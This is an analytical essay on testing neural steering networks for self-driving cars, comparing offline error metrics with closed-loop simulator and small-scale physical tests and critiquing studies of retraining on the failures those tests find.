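Repeating a test doesn't help if the simulator gives the same wrong result every time. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) ran the same roads in two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity's. BeamNG models a car as weights joined by springs, so the body can bend, while Udacity's simulator treats the car as rigid. The networks were versions of DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch trained on images from every simulator in the study.

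On one group of roads, with three turns and a maximum curvature of 0.25, DAVE-2 never failed in BeamNG but did fail in Udacity's simulator. To find out which result to trust, Biagiola and colleagues used a third simulator that closely models a real 1:16-scale radio-controlled car. DAVE-2 passed on all of these roads there.

The method multiplies the two simulators' failure rates for each group of roads. If a network fails on 80% of a group in both simulators, the combined value is 0.64, but if it never fails in one of them, the value is zero. The table shows how well each measure correlates with the failure rates in the third simulator. "Translated" means a generative model made the simulated images look like photographs.

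| Network and images | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, plain | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur, plain | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch, plain | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| DAVE-2, translated | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur, translated | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch, translated | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The combination had the highest correlation in four of the six cases, though its lead for Chauffeur with translated images was only 0.005. It mainly helps testers who don't know which simulator is better, because they usually avoid relying on the worse one. But for Epoch with translated images, it did worse than either simulator alone. The highest correlation in the table, 0.73 for BeamNG alone, accounts for only a little over half of the variation in failure rates.

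*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) extends the idea by searching two simulators at once for failures they share. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms, but it discards any real failure that only one simulator can reproduce, such as a skid that depends on how the car's body flexes. The simulators may also share simplifications. Biagiola and colleagues gave all three simulators the same plain asphalt road on green grass, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show how the networks perform on roads with worn markings, parked cars or hills.

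## Whether a wrong angle becomes a driving failure

DeepXplore, DeepTest and DeepRoad report a failure when a single steering angle predicted for a recorded image breaks a rule, while searches such as DeepJanus report one only when a simulated car leaves its lane. The effect of a wrong angle on the road depends on how long the error lasts, whether the next errors are in the same direction, and how the network steers once the car is out of position.

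### One degree for a second or for a frame

The bicycle model is a standard approximation that merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. Suppose a car is driving straight at speed *v* and its front wheels turn by a small angle δ, measured in radians. The car then changes direction at a rate of *v*δ/*L*, where *L* is the distance between its axles, and after *t* seconds it has moved sideways by

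$$y=\frac{v^2\,\delta\,t^2}{2L}$$

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), with 2.8 metres between the axles, an error of 1 degree (0.0175 radians) held for one second gives

$$y=\frac{15^2\times0.0175\times1^2}{2\times2.8}\approx0.7\text{ metres}$$

If the error lasts one 0.05-second frame, the car turns by 0.27 degrees, or 0.0047 radians. Over the next second it drifts 15 × 0.0047 ≈ 0.07 metres, a tenth as far.

Both results assume a flat, straight road, a constant speed, tyres that don't slip and wheels that turn to each new angle instantly. The second also assumes that the network steers straight ahead after the bad frame, neither correcting the error nor repeating it. Both assume that the angles are those of the front wheels. If they are steering-wheel angles, which turn the front wheels about a fifteenth as far, the distances shrink to about 5 centimetres and half a centimetre.

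By the same formula, a 10-degree error on one frame also produces about 0.7 metres of drift over the next second. A real car would drift less, because its steering motor couldn't turn the wheels that far in a twentieth of a second and its tyres couldn't produce the sideways acceleration of 14 m/s² that the formula implies. The 1-degree error is more dangerous if it continues. After one second it has turned the car 5.4 degrees off course, which carries the car another 1.4 metres sideways in the following second even if the steering is perfect by then.

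An average error doesn't distinguish steering errors that accumulate from those that mostly cancel out. Suppose two networks are both wrong by exactly 1 degree on every frame, but one always errs to the left and the other alternates between left and right. In one second, the first car drifts 70 centimetres off course and the other drifts 3.5 centimetres, yet an offline test gives both networks the same score.

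A steady error doesn't always end in a crash either, because the network can react to the car's new position. Suppose a network constantly pulls 0.3 degrees to the left, but steers 0.5 degrees back towards the centre for every metre the car has strayed. If the car doesn't start weaving, it settles 0.6 metres left of centre, where the pull and the correction cancel. With a weaker correction of 0.2 degrees per metre, it settles 1.5 metres left of centre, which puts its left side well over the line of an ordinary lane. Frames recorded by a human driver who stays near the centre show the pull, but they show very little of the correction.

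### Offline error and driving success

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well offline error predicts driving performance. They trained 45 networks that differed in their training data, design and training method, and saved copies at several stages of training. They tested each copy on 25 trips through a simulated town in CARLA, among other vehicles and pedestrians. The networks controlled only the steering, while a program with full information about the town controlled the speed.

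The table gives the correlation between each offline measure and the share of trips completed, in a town and weather that the networks had not seen in training. (The signs are left out, since a larger error always went with fewer completed trips.)

| Offline measure | Recorded images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Mean squared error | Front camera, with deliberate disturbances to the steering | 0.54 |
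| Mean squared error | Front camera and two side cameras | 0.77 |
| Mean absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Share of frames with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | Front camera | 0.65 |
| Share of frames with a large error relative to the correct angle | Front camera | 0.64 |

The usual offline score accounts for about 15% of the variation in driving success, based on the square of the first correlation. With side cameras, it accounts for 59%. The side cameras and the disturbances both supply views from which the car has to recover, an ability that ordinary recordings don't test.

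Codevilla and colleagues expected that adding up errors over successive frames would also help, since a bias accumulates and random noise largely cancels. Summing didn't improve the correlation over plain absolute error. The reason may be that, under the bicycle model, a sum over frames near the lane centre estimates how far the car would drift without correction, but the outcome depends on how the network steers once the car has drifted.

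Some of the networks with larger offline errors drove at least as well as those with smaller ones. In the familiar town, a network trained without any safeguard against overfitting had twice the squared error of one trained with heavy dropout, but it completed 92% of its trips while the other completed 76%. The difference is only four trips out of 25, so chance could explain it. A second pair gives much stronger evidence, since the two networks had similar average errors but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The one that crashed made a large, brief mistake in a turn, so a short error isn't always harmless. The car has less room on a bend or at a junction, and a late turn can leave it facing the wrong road.

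A developer might use offline error to choose between versions of a network. Codevilla and colleagues made 12 such choices, and the version with the lowest squared error drove best in six of them. Choosing at random would have found the best version four or five times. Choosing by a measure based on relative error found it ten times.

These correlations are somewhat noisy, because 25 trips give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Codevilla and colleagues also left out the half of the networks with the worst offline scores, which tends to lower a correlation. The 0.39 therefore reflects how well offline error ranks fairly accurate networks. Offline error would do better at separating a decent network from a very poor one.

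### Failures that recorded images miss

Haq and colleagues studied a related question, whether offline and online tests agree on individual drives. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) covered two of the Udacity contest networks. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* extended the work to three: Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, which combines a convolutional network with a recurrent one. The team ran 90 scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, chosen so that every pair of settings for road, weather, vehicle and surroundings occurred at least once.

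In the offline test, the simulator produced images along a reference drive, each with a correct steering angle. A network failed if its average error over the drive was 2.5 degrees or more. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car and failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the lane's centre.

| Network | Passes both | Fails only in the closed loop | Fails only offline | Fails both |
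|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The offline and closed-loop verdicts disagreed in 46% of the scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. The offline test caught 74 of the 224 closed-loop failures, or a third. In one drive that it missed, the error was below 1 degree on every frame, but the car still drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre. At 15 m/s, a steady error of 1 degree would carry the car that far in about a second and a half.

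Only two drives failed offline but passed in the closed loop. Both were just inside the closed-loop limit, and Haq and colleagues found that the cars would have crossed it on a longer road. They conclude that large offline errors always led to serious failures. But the cars failed in 83% of all drives, so the offline test could have raised a false alarm on only the 46 safe ones.

More importantly, this result doesn't apply to DeepTest's violations. DeepTest counts violations in single frames, while Haq and colleagues averaged the error over a whole drive, and a network must be wrong much of the time to average more than 2.5 degrees. In a 30-second drive at 20 frames a second, a 10-degree error in one frame adds less than 0.02 degrees to the average, so this comparison could not have found brief errors that the car corrects.

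The 2.5-degree limit is also too loose. Haq and colleagues meant it to be the steering error that would move a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. The car covers 22.5 metres in that time, and a straight line that ends one metre to the side is 2.5 degrees off course. But a car with a steering error keeps turning, so it follows a curve. In the bicycle model, an error of 2.5 degrees at the front wheels would move it almost four metres sideways, and about 0.6 degrees would move it one metre. A stricter limit would have caught more of the failures, though it might also have raised more false alarms.

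Correcting the limit wouldn't remove all the disagreement. The rank correlation between average steering error and greatest distance from the lane's centre doesn't depend on a limit, and it was below 0.5 for all three networks. Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, under which the offline test, which takes fewer resources, could replace the simulation. No rule they found predicted agreement between the two with more than 71% accuracy.

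### The moments before a failure

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the earlier two-network comparison and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had two main objections to how the earlier study compared the verdicts.

First, the average covers the entire drive, so good steering at the start can hide bad steering at the end. Suppose a network is wrong by 0.5 degrees for 55 seconds and then by 5 degrees for the last 5 seconds, when the car leaves the road. Its average error is about 0.9 degrees, so it passes. It would easily fail if the average covered only the last 5 seconds.

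Second, the correct angles come from a separate drive by the simulator's autopilot. The autopilot stays in its lane while the network drifts towards the edge, so the images from the two drives differ just before the failure. The autopilot's angles therefore don't show how the network should have steered from its car's position.

Stocco and colleagues therefore examined only the images leading up to each failure, both in a simulator and with a small radio-controlled car. For each image, they found the most similar-looking labelled image in the training data and used its steering angle as the correct one. High steering errors now nearly always coincided with driving failures, with few missed failures and few false alarms. In most sequences that led to a failure, they could see the errors accumulate.

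This is good evidence that driving failures show up in the individual angles, but weaker evidence that offline testing could have found those failures. A tester can't select the moments before a failure until the network has driven a car and failed, and the images from those moments exist only because the network steered the car there. DeepTest and DeepRoad use frames from a human driver who didn't leave the lane. The two studies are consistent if the steering errors appear in images like those from before a failure and recorded driving seldom contains such images.

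### Altering the image while the car drives

A tester can also add the fog or blur to the camera's images during a closed-loop test. The tester then judges the result by the car's position, so they don't need a correct angle for every altered frame. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) did this in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* with a version of DAVE-2 that controls both steering and speed.

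The tests used two simulators, Udacity's and one for Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled car. In each simulator, the network drove ten roads at five strengths of every alteration, for 50 drives per alteration. A drive failed if the car left its lane or didn't finish within 200 seconds. The table includes most of the kinds of alteration that DeepTest applied to recorded frames, and a few others.

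| Alteration | Completed drives, Udacity simulator | Completed drives, Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Zigzag lines | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 86% | 98% |
| Gaussian blur | 94% | 94% |
| Brightness | 92% | 96% |
| Contrast | 90% | 52% |
| Fog | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| Scaling | 70% | 46% |
| Translation | 20% | 64% |

The researchers capped each alteration at the strongest setting at which they could still understand the scene. Even so, the car completed at least 92% of its drives in both simulators with altered brightness, and at least 94% with blur.

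An alteration can affect the driving even when the car completes the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured jitter, which is how quickly the car's distance from the lane centre changes relative to the lane's width. In successful drives in Udacity's simulator, jitter rose from 2.8% without any alteration to 17% with zigzag lines and 45% with Gaussian noise. The car moved about much more but stayed in its lane. An offline test might well have reported many of those frames as errors, but a car can correct errors of this kind.

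The contrast between noise and translation fits the bicycle model. Random noise presumably changes from frame to frame, so the steering errors it causes can largely cancel. A shifted image displaces the road in the same direction on every frame, as a misaligned camera would, so the error persists. This is only one possible explanation, because the alterations also differ in how much they change the picture. A human driver who saw only the shifted image might also leave the lane.

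Some failures had nothing to do with the steering angle. With more saturated colours in the Donkey Car simulator, the network stayed in its lane but failed 27 of its 50 drives because it drove too slowly and ran out of time.

Altering images during a drive can delay the steering, a problem that doesn't arise with recorded images. Lambertenghi and colleagues allowed 33 milliseconds for each alteration, the time between frames at 30 frames a second. They dropped zoom blur because it took 96 milliseconds. A car at 15 m/s travels 1.4 metres in that time, and it could leave its lane because the steering came late rather than because the network misread the image.

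The two simulators also give different results for snow and fog, as simulators did for plain roads. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the cars' physics differ, but they also trained the network separately for each simulator. The results can't show which simulator is closer to a real car.

### From the simulator to a small car

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a simulator with a physical track. The researchers used a Donkey Car one-sixteenth the size of a real car, on a track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, and recreated the room, track and camera in the simulator. The car drove at up to 5 km/h with no traffic.

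Researchers trained DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch once on simulated images and once on real ones. All six networks then drove 50 laps without leaving the track. The distributions of each network's steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between the simulated and physical settings, but the distributions of its paths differed. The physical car's path was less smooth, with sharper corrections, which a tester comparing only the angles would have missed. Camera noise and delays in the car's motors are possible causes.

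Stocco and colleagues then altered the images during 642 one-lap drives. In most drives, they applied one of 19 ordinary corruptions, such as blur, fog or low contrast, at one of five strengths. In the others, they digitally added a fixed adversarial pattern to every frame or only near bends. They had calculated this pattern from each network's weights to push its steering to one side.

| Outcome | Corruptions, simulator | Corruptions, real track | Adversarial, simulator | Adversarial, real track |
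|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the track | 88 | 79 | 4 | 14 |
| Left it and returned | 45 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Left it for good | 152 | 191 | 28 | 22 |

With ordinary corruptions, the physical car left the track in 72% of drives and the simulated car in 69%, but the physical car recovered much less often. Changes to contrast, brightness and saturation had the clearest effect, with the simulated car staying on the track in 18 of 45 such drives and the physical car in 7. A simulator can therefore predict that a car will leave the track but overestimate how often it will recover.

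Stocco and colleagues also scored each drive by whether the car recovered and how early it failed. The score was the same in both settings for 58% of the corruption tests, worse on the real track for 27% and worse in the simulator for 15%. With the adversarial pattern, the score was never worse on the real track. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real images partly disrupts a precise pattern. That would also help explain why DeepBillboard's printed pictures had much less effect than predicted.

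The comparison doesn't isolate the simulator's faults, because the two settings used separately trained networks. Chauffeur failed 8 of 12 adversarial drives in the simulator and none on the track, but that gap could come from differences between the two trained copies of Chauffeur. Each test was also a single lap, so some of the mismatches may be chance. A toy car at walking pace also shows little about how tyres or suspension would affect a recovery at 15 m/s.

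Of 86 tests that the networks passed in the simulator, 25 ended in failure on the real track. Stocco and colleagues tried to predict these failures by running each network many times on the same image with random neurons switched off and measuring how much the steering angle varied. Repeating on the real track only the 42 tests where the angle varied most would have caught 21 of the 25 failures. The four missed failures are 16% of all the failures, and the 5% reported in the paper is their share of all 86 tests.

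*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) applies the same alterations at the same strengths offline and in vehicle-in-the-loop tests, where a physical vehicle responds to the model's output. For the camera-based model, none of the five alterations with the highest offline squared error were among the five that caused the most driving failures. A top-five list is a coarse measure, and other measures showed moderate agreement between offline and vehicle results. Agreement was weaker for a model that drives by LiDAR. A tester who used offline error to choose a few alterations to try on a vehicle could therefore choose the wrong ones.

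### The thousands of erroneous behaviours

DeepTest's 6,339 violations are altered frames on which the steering was wrong by its rule, and the paper gives no way to estimate how many crashes they would cause. If its tolerance was 3.4 degrees at the front wheels, an error just over the limit on one frame would make the car drift about 24 centimetres sideways in the next second at 15 m/s. The same error held for a second would move the car 2.4 metres sideways. If the Udacity labels record steering-wheel angles instead, these distances fall to about 4 and 36 centimetres.

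DeepTest and DeepRoad would have been more useful if they had reported how many successive frames had errors in the same direction, which they could have calculated because the frames come from continuous video. Rambo's 4,112 violations in fog probably include long runs of neighbouring frames, which would be more worrying than the same number scattered over many drives. DeepXplore's disagreements are even harder to interpret, because they don't show which network was wrong or for how long.

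The early totals could also understate the number of driving failures. A network that steers slightly too far to one side can pass every frame and still leave its lane, as happened in one drive where Haq and colleagues measured errors below 1 degree throughout. In two thirds of the closed-loop failures in their study, the average error was small enough to pass the offline test, though some of those drives may have included single frames with large errors. The number of offline violations is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of driving failures.

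Offline tests are still worth running because they are fast. Haq and colleagues' simulated drives took up to 30 minutes each, while a network can process thousands of recorded frames in far less time. A network with a large average error on ordinary frames isn't worth testing in a simulator. Recorded images also contain real glare, worn markings and camera noise, which simulators reproduce poorly. Developers can rerun the same frames after every update to see where the steering has changed.

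These tests would be more informative if they included images taken from off-centre positions. Developers who record with side cameras, as NVIDIA did for DAVE-2, could keep some of those images out of training and check whether the network steers back towards the centre. They could then add fog or blur to the same images to check whether it still does so when the road is harder to see.

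## Retraining on the failures that tests find

A programmer who finds a bug can often correct one faulty line and leave the rest of the program alone. A steering network has no such line, so developers try to repair it by training it on its own failures. The procedure is a loop:

1. Find images or driving situations in which the network steers badly.
2. Label each one with the angle that the network should have given.
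3. Mix these examples into the original training data.
4. Train the network further, or again from the beginning.
5. Test the new version.

The oracle problem is harder when the failures need labels for retraining. To report a violation, a tester only needs to know that the steering angle is wrong by more than a few degrees, but training fits the network to the exact angle on the label, even if that angle is wrong. Retraining also changes weights that the network uses on every road, so a repair for fog can alter the steering in sunshine.

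### Where the labels come from

The easiest way to label an altered image is to reuse the seed image's label. If a human driver steered 2 degrees left on a sunny frame, the foggy copy is also labeled 2 degrees left. This is reasonable as long as the road stays visible and in the same place, but the label becomes wrong when an alteration moves the road within the image.

Suppose a network correctly steers 3 degrees to the right when the road ahead appears off to the right. A tester adds shifted copies of straight-road frames, which look the same but are labeled zero. If these copies make up 30% of such views in the new training data, mean squared error is lowest at the average label, 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.1 degrees, so the retrained network corrects too weakly. But a retest with the same kind of label would show an improvement, because the squared error on the shifted copies has fallen from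 9 to 4.4.

Pei and colleagues take their labels from a majority vote among networks. When three networks split two to one, the majority's label is no more reliable than a single network's. If each network is right on 80% of the altered images and their mistakes are independent, a fifth of the labels from these split votes are wrong. For steering, a developer could replace the vote with the middle angle (−3 for predictions of −4, −3 and 10 degrees), but if the first two networks share a fault, the third will learn it. Training on shared labels also makes the networks more alike, so the next round of differential testing would find fewer disagreements even if none of the networks steered any better.

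In a simulator, the built-in autopilot can label images with steering angles, even for places where no human driver has been, such as the edge of the lane. A network trained on these labels copies the autopilot's habits, including any bad ones. Because the autopilot doesn't use the camera, it steers just as precisely in fog too thick to see through. The network learns nothing useful from images of such fog, because two almost identical grey images may be correctly labelled 5 degrees left and 5 degrees right, and its best answer to both is to drive straight ahead.

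### The first results

DeepXplore reports a retraining result for three LeNet classifiers of handwritten digits. Pei and colleagues trained them on 60,000 ordinary images, added 100 that DeepXplore had generated, and trained for five more epochs. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than when they added 100 randomly selected images or 100 adversarial ones.

The comparison is fair because each case uses the same number of images, but the size of the gain is puzzling. Yan and colleagues used the same three designs, and their networks classified 98.6% to 99.0% of ordinary digits correctly before any retraining. That leaves at most 1.4 percentage points to gain, so a lead of 3 points would require weaker networks or harder test images. The experiment also doesn't show whether retraining improves steering.

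Tian and colleagues retrained only one steering network, Epoch. They made foggy and rainy copies of the frames from one Udacity drive. They added a random 66% of these copies to the original training data, retrained Epoch, and tested it on the other 34% and on the unaltered versions of those frames.

| Test images | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Fog | 0.18 | 0.10 |
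| Rain | 0.13 | 0.07 |

These figures are probably RMSEs, like the paper's other "mean squared" errors, so the typical error in fog fell from 4.5 to 2.5 degrees on the paper's 25-degree scale. A network that always drives straight ahead has an RMSE of about 0.21 on Udacity images, so the original Epoch was little better than that in fog. The paper's headline improvement of 46% is for rain.

Tian and colleagues didn't retrain Rambo, although its fog failures made up nearly two thirds of all the violations that DeepTest reported.

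### Near-identical frames in training and testing

Tian and colleagues don't discuss the effect of their random split, but it probably makes retraining seem more effective than it is. The images are video frames, and neighbouring frames may be only a metre apart. If the team altered every frame, the chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also in the test set is 0.34², or about 12%. The other 88% of test frames would have at least one neighbour in the training data, with almost the same view and steering angle.

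The foggy and rainy copies of a frame could also be split between the training and test sets. If the team sampled them independently, the network would have trained on the foggy copy of about two thirds of the rainy test frames.

A network can do well on such a test by recognising places. If it has learned that a certain barrier goes with steering 4 degrees left, it can steer correctly one metre further on without learning anything about rain. Researchers call this leakage, because information about the test images gets into the training data.

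The results in rain fit this explanation. After retraining, Epoch's error was lower on the rainy frames (0.07) than on unaltered frames from the same drive (0.09). Rain doesn't make the road easier to see, so a network that had only learned to cope with rain should do about equally well on both. Epoch had just trained on rainy and foggy frames from this drive, while the unaltered ones were apparently new to it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the difference is small and the paper doesn't report how much the error varies between training runs.

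Keeping a whole drive out of training would prevent this kind of leakage, as long as that drive follows a different road. Splitting one drive into long blocks with gaps between them would be a weaker alternative.

### What a convincing test needs

A developer who wants to know whether retraining has made a car safer needs a more demanding test than the ones above. It should include:

- **Roads that the network hasn't seen**, so that it can't rely on recognising places.
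- **Kinds of weather that weren't in the retraining data.** A network trained on added fog might also be tested in snow.
- **Real images of bad weather.** A network can learn to ignore the streaks that a Photoshop filter draws and still fail in rain that blurs the windscreen.
- **Closed-loop driving**, to check whether retraining has weakened the network's ability to return to the middle of its lane.
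- **A baseline with the same amount of ordinary augmentation.** If 1,000 randomly altered images help as much as 1,000 failures, finding the failures wasn't worth the effort.
- **A check for worse steering on clear days.**

Checking the retrained model in ordinary weather matters because most driving takes place there. Suppose a car drives 5% of its distance in fog and fails ten times per 1,000 kilometres there, but only once per 1,000 kilometres in clear weather. Its overall rate is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.45 failures per 1,000 kilometres. If retraining halves the failure rate in fog but raises the clear-weather rate to 1.3, the overall rate rises to about 1.49. The car is now slightly less safe, although a test in fog alone would show a large improvement.

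DeepTest's experiment meets none of these requirements except the last, which it meets only partly because its unaltered frames come from the same drive as the retraining images.

### Choosing images by how surprising they are

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018), Kim, Feldt and Yoo tested whether surprise adequacy could help choose images for retraining. For a DAVE-2 network, they used DeepXplore to generate images with one black rectangle, several small ones, or altered lighting. They then sampled 100 images from four ranges of surprise, each wider than the last, and trained the network on them for five epochs. The table gives the average error over 20 runs.

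| Images used for retraining | One rectangle | Several rectangles | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.096 | 0.382 |
| Lowest quarter of the surprise range | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| Lowest half | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Lowest three quarters | 0.055 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| Whole range | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.060 |

Retraining greatly reduced the error, but the choice of images made hardly any difference. Kim, Feldt and Yoo expected images sampled from the whole range to work best because they would be the most varied. They did work best in 13 of the 23 comparisons, but in none of the three that involved steering. For lighting, they were the worst of the four choices.

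They measured the error on all the generated images, including the 100 that the network had trained on. Elsewhere in the paper they use 700 images of each kind. If they did so here too, one in seven test images was also a training image.

The size of the remaining error raises another doubt. Always answering zero gives an RMSE of 0.21, which is a mean squared error of about 0.044. If the figures in the table are mean squared errors on that scale, as the paper states, the retrained network's error of 0.054 is worse than that of a network that always drives straight ahead. This could easily happen, because the paper describes training on the 100 samples without mentioning the original data, and a network trained only on new examples can lose much of what it had learned. If the figures are RMSEs instead, 0.054 is a very good result. Testing the retrained network on ordinary frames would have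 helped to tell the two cases apart, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

The often-quoted 77.5% improvement is for a digit classifier, not a driving model. It compares two ways of choosing images for retraining. The classifier recognised 15.6% of one kind of adversarial image after retraining with one method and 27.7% with the other, so even the better version got almost three quarters of them wrong. (The paper's text gives 28.69%, but its table gives 27.69%, which matches the 77.5%.)

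### Repairs that don't carry over

Yan and colleagues retrained eight image classifiers in two ways, either on images from coverage-guided testing or on images from PGD, the gradient search for small misleading changes. They then tested the same retrained networks on several kinds of image, which can show whether retraining on one kind also helps on others. The table leaves out one network, VGG-16. The first two columns of results show the change in accuracy in percentage points, and the last shows the accuracy after retraining.

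| Retrained on | Ordinary images | Coverage-guided images | PGD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage-guided images | −16.4 to +4.3 | +1.1 to +6.9 | 0% to 1.1% correct |
| PGD images | −6.1 to −1.1 | −5.2 to +3.4 | 10% to 51% correct |

Yan and colleagues found that training on coverage-guided images helped a little against more images of that kind but gave practically no protection against PGD. Training on PGD images helped a lot against PGD but made every network worse on ordinary images. They didn't test a steering network, but their results suggest that retraining one on foggy images might not help it handle glare at all.

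After VGG-16 was retrained on coverage-guided images, its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 92.8% to 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten categories. Yan and colleagues suggest that these images were so heavily altered that the training failed to settle on a good solution. A developer would notice this drop at once, but could miss ResNet-20's serious loss of 16.4 points, because a test using only the altered images would have shown a gain of 1.4 points.

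Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) took more care to prevent leakage in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, a study of networks that detect people in crowded scenes. They trained the original detector on 10,000 images, looked for failures in another 5,000 and kept a separate test set. They counted an altered image as a failure if the detector's score fell to 60% or less of its score on the original, or to 30% or less in a stricter version. For some of the detectors, they also required the altered image to raise neuron coverage.

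The score is mean average precision, which rewards a detector for finding people and penalises false detections. The table shows how much it rose after retraining, relative to its original value.

| Failures used for retraining | Test images | With the coverage condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | Ordinary | 26% | 26% |
| Natural changes | Corrupted | 37% | 39% |
| Natural changes | Adversarial | 60% | 63% |
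| Adversarial changes | Ordinary | 26% | 27% |
| Adversarial changes | Corrupted | 36% | 36% |
| Adversarial changes | Adversarial | 64% | 67% |

The coverage condition did not help. The slightly lower scores don't show that it did harm, since the right-hand column averages only two detectors for each kind of failure.

Unlike Yan and colleagues' results, these gains seem to carry over from natural changes to adversarial ones. But Pavlitskaya and colleagues generated their adversarial test images in advance, apparently against the original detector. Images designed to mislead one network often don't mislead another, as Deng and colleagues found for steering, and a retrained network is to some extent a different network. A new search against the retrained detector might have found as many failures as before. Retrained steering models need a new search too, because handling the old failure images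 correctly doesn't show that failures have become harder to find.

The 26% gain on ordinary images is also suspiciously large for a method that is supposed to repair failures on altered ones. For each failure, Pavlitskaya and colleagues kept both the altered image and its original, and the originals came from the 5,000 images that the first detector hadn't trained on. The retrained detectors therefore had more scenes to learn from as well as more failures. Adding an equal number of ordinary images from the same 5,000 would have shown how much the extra scenes contributed. (The introduction describes the largest average gain as 64 percentage points, but it is a relative increase, from a score of 29% to about 47%.)

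### Choosing the changes that hurt most

A developer can also measure which kinds of alteration a network handles worst and train on more of those. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues choose alterations by measuring the network's sensitivity to them instead of calculating a gradient for every pixel. If blur raised the average steering error to 2 degrees and noise raised it to 9, the next round of training would concentrate on noise. The developer then measures again, because blur may now be the bigger problem.

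This seems better suited to ordinary driving than training against the worst pixel pattern, which a camera would almost never record by chance. Shen and colleagues aim to protect networks against corruption from outside conditions and from faults inside the car, such as sensor noise.

They report improvements of up to 87% on images with several alterations at once and up to 77% on alterations that weren't in the training data. They also report better steering on the original data and compare their approach with other training methods. This covers more of the list above than DeepTest did, since it includes unseen alterations and a check on ordinary images. However, these percentages are best cases, and they are hard to interpret without the starting values. An 87% improvement could mean that accuracy rose from 40% to 75%, or that average error fell from 10 degrees to 1.3. The scores also come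 from datasets, so they don't measure how well a car stays in its lane.

A related method, *AutoJoin* (2022), trains the steering model together with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a clean image from an altered one. Rebuilding has an exact target because the program that adds the noise starts from the clean image, whereas a steering label can be wrong even when the image is perfect.

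### Retraining for the closed loop

In a simulator, testers can compare the old and new versions of a network by letting both drive. Lambertenghi and colleagues collected altered images on randomly generated roads and trained DAVE-2 on them for one more epoch. They then compared the retrained network with the original, using the same measures as in their other closed-loop tests. Such a comparison can show whether a lower steering error keeps the car in its lane. A third version, trained for one more epoch on *unaltered* images from the same roads, would separate the effect of the alterations from the effect of seeing more roads.

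Boundary states are a promising source of training data because they show a network what to do when the car is already in trouble. NVIDIA's side cameras served a similar purpose for DAVE-2, but a search such as Biagiola and Tonella's GenBo can focus on the states that a particular network can't handle. Each time the simulator's autopilot recovers from one of these states, it provides a series of images with suitable steering angles. The states it fails to recover from (11% for the best-trained network) have no usable label. A developer should also test the retrained network on other tracks, because GenBo uses only the training track.

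The autopilot's labels are suitable only if the network drives at a similar speed. If the autopilot brakes to recover from a bad position, its steering angles may be wrong for a car that keeps going at 30 km/h. A developer would then need to train the network to control speed as well, or keep only the recoveries in which the autopilot held its speed.

Diffusion models could add variety to the scenery, provided that the road keeps its shape. If Baresi and colleagues' automatic check let through as many altered roads as in their survey, about 6% of the images in a retraining set would have a steering label that doesn't match the road. Errors in random directions would largely cancel out during training. But if the diffusion model tended to bend the road the same way, and each wrong label was off by 5 degrees, the network would learn a steering bias of about 0.06 × 5 = 0.3 degrees. A bias of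 that size at the front wheels would move a car about 37 centimetres sideways over 20 metres if the network didn't correct it.
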